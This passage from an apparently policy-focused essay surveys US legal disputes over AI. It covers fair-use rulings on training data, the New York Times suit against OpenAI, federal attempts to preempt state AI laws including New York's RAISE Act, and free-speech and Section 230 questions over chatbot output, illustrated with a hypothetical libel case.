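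Licences also matter to the fourth factor. If publishers can sell training rights, an AI company that copies for free deprives them of a fee, which a court might count as market harm. But this argument risks being circular, because companies need to buy training licences only if the law requires them, which is the point in dispute. Existing deals do not show that the law requires licences, since a company may sign one to avoid a lawsuit or to get convenient access to an archive.

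The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, addressed the problem in a draft report on AI training released on 9 May 2025. The office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not, and urged that voluntary licensing efforts continue. It also thought that when licences are available, this should count against a company that copies without one.

The report was a main subject of the Federalist Society forum *AI Training vs. Copyright Law*, which C-SPAN broadcast in July 2025. Rosen moderated, and his two guests came from organisations with opposing interests. Regan Smith was general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers. Meredith Rose worked for Public Knowledge, which later joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supporting an AI company, Ross Intelligence. Rosen joined Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues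 (2025) on the other side of that case in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*. Without a transcript, these affiliations are only a rough guide to what Rose and Smith said.

### The first rulings

Ross had built a search tool for lawyers and trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors add to court decisions. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sued. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas changed his mind about the case and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. He held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against Ross on the fourth factor, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). This reasoning was close to Tepp's argument about licences.

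Two California decisions in June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, went the other way and found that training language models on books was fair use. Both judges called the training highly transformative and refused to count lost training fees as market harm. In Senate testimony that July, the law professor Edward Lee (2025) quoted Judge Vince Chhabria's finding that Meta copied the books to train "innovative tools that can be used to generate diverse text". Tepp had tried to rule out this argument by saying that users, not AI systems, create the new works.

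But neither decision gave AI companies general permission to train on copyrighted work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both depended on the evidence before the court. The *Bartz* judge ruled separately on Anthropic's library of pirated books and did not excuse it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. The settlement is a benchmark for downloading pirated copies, although Mills calls it one for companies that train on unlicensed material.

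Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. He thought that in many cases they could win by showing market dilution, in which a flood of AI-written books reduces sales of human-written ones, even if no AI book copies a particular original. The Copyright Office had taken a similar view. At the 2024 forum, Tepp had made the same complaint about AI putting writers out of business, but partly as a matter of public policy. Chhabria treated it as part of the fourth fair use factor, which makes the argument considerably more useful to a newspaper.

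The Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026, in the first decision by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw.

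Reactions were predictably divided. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the case was a warning to companies such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Little of a headnote may be protected if it simply restates a point of law. Pamela Samuelson, the chair of Authors Alliance, had discussed AI training on a Society podcast in 2023.

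The ruling helps publishers, but less than some headlines suggest. Mills reported that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but the court's own summary of its holding depends on direct competition and similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges took care to say this was not a generative AI case. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool competed more directly with its source than most chatbots do. On the other hand, Jahner described headnotes as relatively uncreative, so a novelist or a newspaper might do better than Thomson Reuters on the second fair use factor.

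### The *Times* case in late 2026

In September 2026 the *Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* sets out their arguments. OpenAI relied on the two California decisions, said that nobody owns reported facts, and cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace *Times* articles. The *Times* denied that the training was transformative. It said the authors who sued in California had not shown that AI outputs competed with their books. It also said Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead of trial judges in another state.

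That last argument has merit, but the Second Circuit's precedents include Google Books. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind Stein either. The *Times* does have two advantages over the California authors. It can show near-copies of its articles, and it can argue that people who read the news through a chatbot have less reason to visit a newspaper.

Stein could also rule differently on the issues that Duan expected to have the same outcome. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has proposed something like this in a brief that supports neither side. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. This would leave developers free to train but make them pay for some of what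 their products display. The 2024 panel, which concentrated on memorised articles, hardly discussed fetching pages to answer questions.

Stein had not ruled by 2 November 2026. The publishers in the litigation were claiming infringement of 10.8 million works, so even modest damages per work would total a very large sum. Three days later, Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the legality of training as unsettled.

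### Property right or burden on innovation?

People who favour limited government can reasonably take either side of this question. Copyright is a form of property that owners can defend through private lawsuits, without a regulator. But it is also a monopoly that Congress grants, and broad copyright gives existing publishers power over technologies they did not invent.

The Society's first podcast on the subject, *Tech Roundup Episode 22*, asked whether the complaints about AI were new or resembled earlier disputes over technology. At the 2024 forum, Tepp and Duan both saw history repeating itself, but they cited different precedents. Tepp recalled technology companies that took most of the income from other people's work, and some that tolerated piracy. Duan recalled the printing press, the photocopier and the video recorder, which the law allowed even though they could be used to infringe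 copyright. Tepp called this a false choice, arguing that an inventor can always buy a licence.

Duan also warned against using copyright to pay people for everything valuable that AI companies take. Much of it is facts or personal data, which copyright does not cover. He said that anyone who wanted payment for all of it might be asking for a regulatory agency. An audience suspicious of agencies had reason to take that point seriously. Tepp agreed that some of the problems went beyond copyright, but his narrower argument concerned unpaid writers, an issue the courts could handle without an agency.

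Republican politicians have divided in the same way. In July 2025 Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing called "Too Big to Prosecute?" on AI companies' mass copying, while the White House avoided the issue in its AI Action Plan, published a week later, according to IAPP's *Fair use or free ride*. The Trump administration has since sided with OpenAI. Axios reported that the Justice Department filed a brief for the company in September 2026, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers.

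Rijo reports that the former Republican senator Rick Santorum and the Abundance Institute, where Neil Chilson works, also support OpenAI's position. Public Knowledge, Rose's employer, filed on the same side, in agreement with the Trump administration.

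## State AI laws, Section 230 and free speech

People who believe in limited government can still disagree about who should regulate AI. Conservative lawyers usually want to leave power with the states. But a company that offers the same chatbot nationwide may then have to follow fifty sets of rules, and some may be as strict as the federal licensing that many of the Society's speakers opposed.

### The Federalist's dilemma

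James Cooper of George Mason University and Evangelos Razis, a policy manager at the software company Workday, wrote about this conflict for the Society's October 2024 symposium. In *The Federalist's Dilemma* (2025), they accept that it is usually good for states to experiment. They object to a patchwork of state AI laws because AI products cross state borders, and they think regulators already have the tools to address consumer harm. But they fear that Congress will rush through a bad law just to stop the states, so they offer two alternatives.

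One option is a national moratorium on state AI laws, which would hold off harmful state rules and give Congress time to think. But companies now have a reason to ask Congress for a national standard, because it would let them escape the state laws. A moratorium would remove that reason, and Congress might then never write new rules even if AI turned out to need them.

The other is to honour choice-of-law clauses, in which the parties to a contract choose which state's law applies. If a Texas company sold a tutoring chatbot to a family in Illinois under a contract specifying Texas law, Illinois would have to accept Texas's AI rules for that sale. Razis and Cooper take this idea from the legal scholar Larry Ribstein. They expect companies to compete for customers partly through the law they choose, and states to compete by writing efficient laws.

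This could work well for a hospital that compares contracts before it buys diagnostic software, but it would do less for a family that never reads the terms. It would not help people who have no contract with the company, such as a job applicant whom an employer's algorithm rejects.

### One national market or fifty experiments?

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws on 22 May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law that specifically targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Adam Thierer had suggested a "learning period moratorium" at a Society forum a year earlier. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman about a "10-year learning period" at a Senate hearing. Tech Policy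 Press' *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate* includes a clip of the hearing.

On 28 May the Regulatory Transparency Project released a podcast in which Thierer, Kevin Frazier and the technology policy researcher Scott Babwah Brennen debated the proposal. According to the R Street Institute's *AI on the Senate Floor*, they discussed how to protect privacy and online safety without slowing America in an AI "arms race". The podcast has no transcript, but Thierer and Frazier argued their positions in writing for a House hearing later that year.

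Thierer's case was mainly economic. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he argued that AI systems become more useful as more people use them, so state rules that obstruct data sharing or keep companies from reaching customers do unusual damage. He also thought America needed a national framework to have enough computing power to compete with China. These arguments are stronger against state limits on data sharing, which could fragment the market, than against requirements to publish a safety plan, which probably would not.

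Frazier relied more on history, citing Hamilton and Madison in *Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* on the period before the Constitution, when states obstructed one another's trade. He concluded that the most advanced AI models are a federal matter because they affect national security and economic stability. In Notice & Comment, he argued that inaction by Congress is not an invitation for the states to step in. He expected disputes over jurisdiction, and possibly national discord, if all fifty states tested the limits of their authority.

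The history is a good argument for letting Congress override state AI laws, but a weaker one that states must not regulate AI while Congress does nothing, since states have long applied their own safety and fraud laws to companies that operate nationwide.

The Society had also invited a supporter of state regulation. Sunny Gandhi's organisation, Encode, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required testing of advanced AI systems. Gandhi joined Frazier and the policy analyst Dean Ball on a podcast in March 2025, the Federalist Society's *How are the States Approaching AI?*

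Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, makes a fuller case for letting states experiment in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He argues that AI is too big and changes too fast for one regulator, and that many independent legislatures will find ideas that a single one would miss. He calls the cost of compliance a "rounding error" for large AI companies, and says the laws that apply to smaller ones mostly require notices and transparency. He has seen no systematic evidence that state laws have slowed innovation.

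Many of those laws are new, so the lack of evidence does not prove much yet. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, quoted in Reason (2025), thinks a patchwork of state laws would impose substantial costs and still fail to protect consumers.

Both sides may be exaggerating what the states are doing. A survey in Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* found that most state bills do not regulate how AI systems are built. Developers therefore have less to fear than the number of bills suggests, and a broad moratorium would block many laws that have little to do with developing AI.

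### The moratorium's defeat

Several Republican senators called the moratorium a "giveaway to Big Tech" and wanted states to keep regulating until Congress passed its own rules. According to Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025), some lawmakers also doubted that it complied with the Byrd Rule, which limits this kind of bill to budgetary matters. It was also unclear which AI systems the moratorium covered, a weakness that Hung (2026) examines. Seanhenry VanDyke had raised the same problem about licensing at the Society's 2023 forum.

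Supporters narrowed the proposal at the last minute, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the bill, according to lawyers on Paul, Weiss' *The State of US AI Policy*. Thierer discussed the vote as a guest on Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues' (2025) podcast *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames*. Opposition to preemption in general was weaker than the margin suggests, because some senators objected only to banning state laws before a federal standard existed. The administration's AI Action Plan endorsed a more limited version later that month, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

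Republicans tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in Lawfare against trying to settle the division of authority over AI in one provision, because the problem was too complex (Bullock, 2025). By early December, House majority leader Steve Scalise had said that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley were also opposed, and Reason predicted that a standalone bill would fall short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

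### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, list its main instructions:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and restrict some broadband funding to the states that have them.
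- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI systems alter "truthful outputs".
- White House staff must draft a preemption bill, which is to leave alone state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Bullock made this point about a draft order that leaked in November and contained most of the same instructions. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), Bullock expected most of the draft's legal theories to fail against the best-known state laws.

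### Would New York's law survive?

New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

A federal law can preempt a state law in several ways. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating something, or regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. A state law is also preempted if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The moratorium would have used the first method, and it would have blocked the RAISE Act, which specifically targets AI models. After the moratorium failed, the administration needed another federal law to preempt state AI laws.

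The FCC has little basis for preempting state AI laws. The Communications Act gives it some power to override state laws on telecommunications and "information services", but under existing precedents AI systems are neither. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FTC theory does not fit the RAISE Act either, because reporting an incident does not require a company to change a model's answers. That theory mainly threatens Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado might not defend the law vigorously, since Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed it, has supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

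The other route is the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that trade even when Congress has passed no law. There are two main tests:

1. **Discrimination.** A state generally may not favour its own businesses over those from elsewhere. The RAISE Act treats a New York developer and a Californian one alike, so it should pass.
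2. **Excessive burden.** Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz relies on the second test, arguing that laws like the RAISE Act are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgement for New York's legislature. He notes that in *Pike* the Supreme Court struck down a rule about packing cantaloupes in Arizona and said it was not dealing with a safety law.

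Bullock also relies on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The case was slightly less decisive than he suggests, because six justices kept the *Pike* test. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* objects that regulating AI is nothing like regulating "pencils and pork bellies". That is a fair reason for Congress to act, but a challenger in court would still have to show that publishing a safety plan burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits New Yorkers, which would be difficult.

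The order's funding threat might change state policy even if none of these arguments succeeds. Bullock thought it had the most potential of any provision to do so. It applies to an estimated $21 billion or more in broadband grants that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. States could sue to recover the money, and in November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected similar conditions that tied transport grants to immigration enforcement. But a lawsuit might take years. California and New York can afford to wait, while smaller conservative states with large rural populations need the money more, so the threat may work best on the states where Trump has the most support.

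Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by April 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026). The White House had produced a national framework, which a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment* discusses along with the dormant commerce clause. Neither that framework nor the executive order can displace New York's RAISE Act by itself. That would require an act of Congress or a court ruling against New York.

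### Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's output?

Some state AI laws face a different objection, that they violate the right to free speech. Ryan Bangert and Jeremy Tedesco of Alliance Defending Freedom wrote about this for the 2024 symposium in "The Ghost in the Machine". Bangert told The Daily Signal that generative AI is complex software that predicts what comes next. Because it has no mind, he said, it is "not a First Amendment rights-bearing entity".

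That leaves open whether the company behind it can claim the right. The paper draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it chooses and arranges posts, much as a newspaper editor does.

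Several justices had doubts about AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would happen if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool decide what that meant. In that case, perhaps no human would have made an expressive choice. In *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine* (2025), Bangert concluded that the First Amendment protects editorial decisions that humans make and algorithms carry out, but may not protect decisions that AI makes with little human involvement.

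A chatbot falls between the two. Its developers choose the training data and the guardrails, but nobody at the company chooses each sentence. On Bangert's reasoning, a company would have a good case against a law that dictated a chatbot's general political outlook, but a weaker one if it claimed a particular sentence as its own expression.

Barthold (2026) argues more broadly in *AI + 1A* that developers exercise editorial control when they design a model, and that people have a right to receive information whatever its source. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), by contrast, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign senders could not claim free speech rights themselves. But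 people wrote that propaganda, so *Lamont* does not fully refute Atkinson and colleagues' argument.

On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared" to call a Character.AI chatbot's output speech at that stage of a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot for her son's suicide. Mintz reported that the judge had ruled that the output was not speech, which overstates the ruling.

Free speech protection for AI developers would also restrict conservative governments. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* defends a developer's right to build an ideologically biased model, and says Trump's demand for AI free of such bias violates the spirit of the First Amendment. That objection is weaker when the government is only choosing which AI systems to buy.

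The Society's January 2025 faculty conference included a panel on "Regulation of Algorithms" that brought together complaints about political bias and racial bias. The panelists were Eugene Volokh, a leading free-speech scholar, Saurabh Vishnubhakat, Gregory Dickinson, Christina Mulligan and Dhruva Krishna. According to Volokh's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *"Regulation of Algorithms" Panel at Federalist Society Faculty Conference*, they were to discuss algorithms that choose news stories, answer prompts and decide who gets a mortgage or a job interview. The post does not summarise the panelists' arguments.

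### A chatbot invents a crime

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Maria Lopez, a dentist in Ohio. The chatbot answers that she was convicted of insurance fraud in 2019 and cites a newspaper article that does not exist. Lopez has never committed a crime, and nobody had ever accused her of one. She sues the company for libel.

If a user had posted the same lie on Facebook, Section 230 would protect Facebook. Under the law, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". Such a provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The company therefore needs to show that someone else provided the sentence about Lopez.

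The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Emerging Technology* page lists several recordings on Section 230, including panels on *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Anderson v. TikTok*, but these recordings are about platforms that carry other people's posts. The debate about how Section 230 applies to chatbots has mostly taken place outside the Society.

The case for protecting the company is that a model learns everything from other people's text and writes only when a user prompts it. The James Madison Institute says most chatbot providers resemble the online services that Section 230 protects. Arias, a scholar whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, argues that all of a model's content comes from third parties, so its provider is not the speaker. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, warns that leaving generative AI out of Section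 230 could hold back innovation and deprive people of useful tools.

The argument against applying Section 230 is that no third party ever said Lopez was a criminal. The words "convicted" and "fraud" may have come from other people, but the model combined them into a new accusation. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, said in Lawfare's *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* that they doubt it covers generative AI. The policy scholar Matt Perault thinks it does not, and debated the question on a Lawfare podcast with Jess Miers, then of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress.

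The second answer is more convincing when the chatbot invented the crime, but it would not apply to everything a chatbot writes. If the chatbot had copied the accusation from a blog, the company could plausibly say that the blogger provided it. If the user had typed the accusation and asked the chatbot to correct the spelling, the company would have an even stronger case.

Companies' two main defences are also in tension. The more they describe a chatbot's answers as their own expression, to gain First Amendment protection, the harder it is to say that someone else provided them, as Section 230 requires. Miers, by then a law professor, told a Cato Institute conference that training a chatbot to recognise appropriate content involves "a lot of human, intentional decisions", according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026). That description supports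 a claim to editorial control, but it also makes the company look partly responsible for the output. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *NetChoice* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, and therefore outside Section 230.

Even without Section 230, Lopez might lose. She would generally have to prove that the company was at fault, and the company would point to its warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI over ChatGPT's false claim linking the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who saw the claim did not believe it. Volokh, who has argued that Section 230 does not cover output like this, was the speaker at a Federalist Society student chapter event, *Chat GPT and Libel Law*. On a Hoover Institution podcast in 2025, he also discussed a conservative activist's libel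 suit against Meta. In April 2026 he joined Sarah Shirazyan on a Stanford Federalist Society panel whose topics included "liability without platform immunity".

### Will AI companies face the same lawsuits as social media?

The description of the Federalist Society's 2025 convention panel, *AI for the Law, and Law for AI*, lists three questions for the speakers, who included a lawyer from OpenAI: whether five years of lawsuits against social media companies help predict how AI will fare in court, whether AI will face a similar "techlash", and how national security might affect the law. The speakers' answers are only in the audio.

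In the social media cases, plaintiffs argued around Section 230 by suing over the design of the products, including features such as infinite scroll, instead of over what users had posted. Mobile Dev Memo's *Considering the future of Section 230 (with Ben Sperry)* discusses jury verdicts against Meta and Google and how such cases fit with the First Amendment. The Character.AI suit similarly treats a chatbot as a defective product. AI companies may be more exposed to these claims than social media companies were, because a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself produces the words as well as delivering them.
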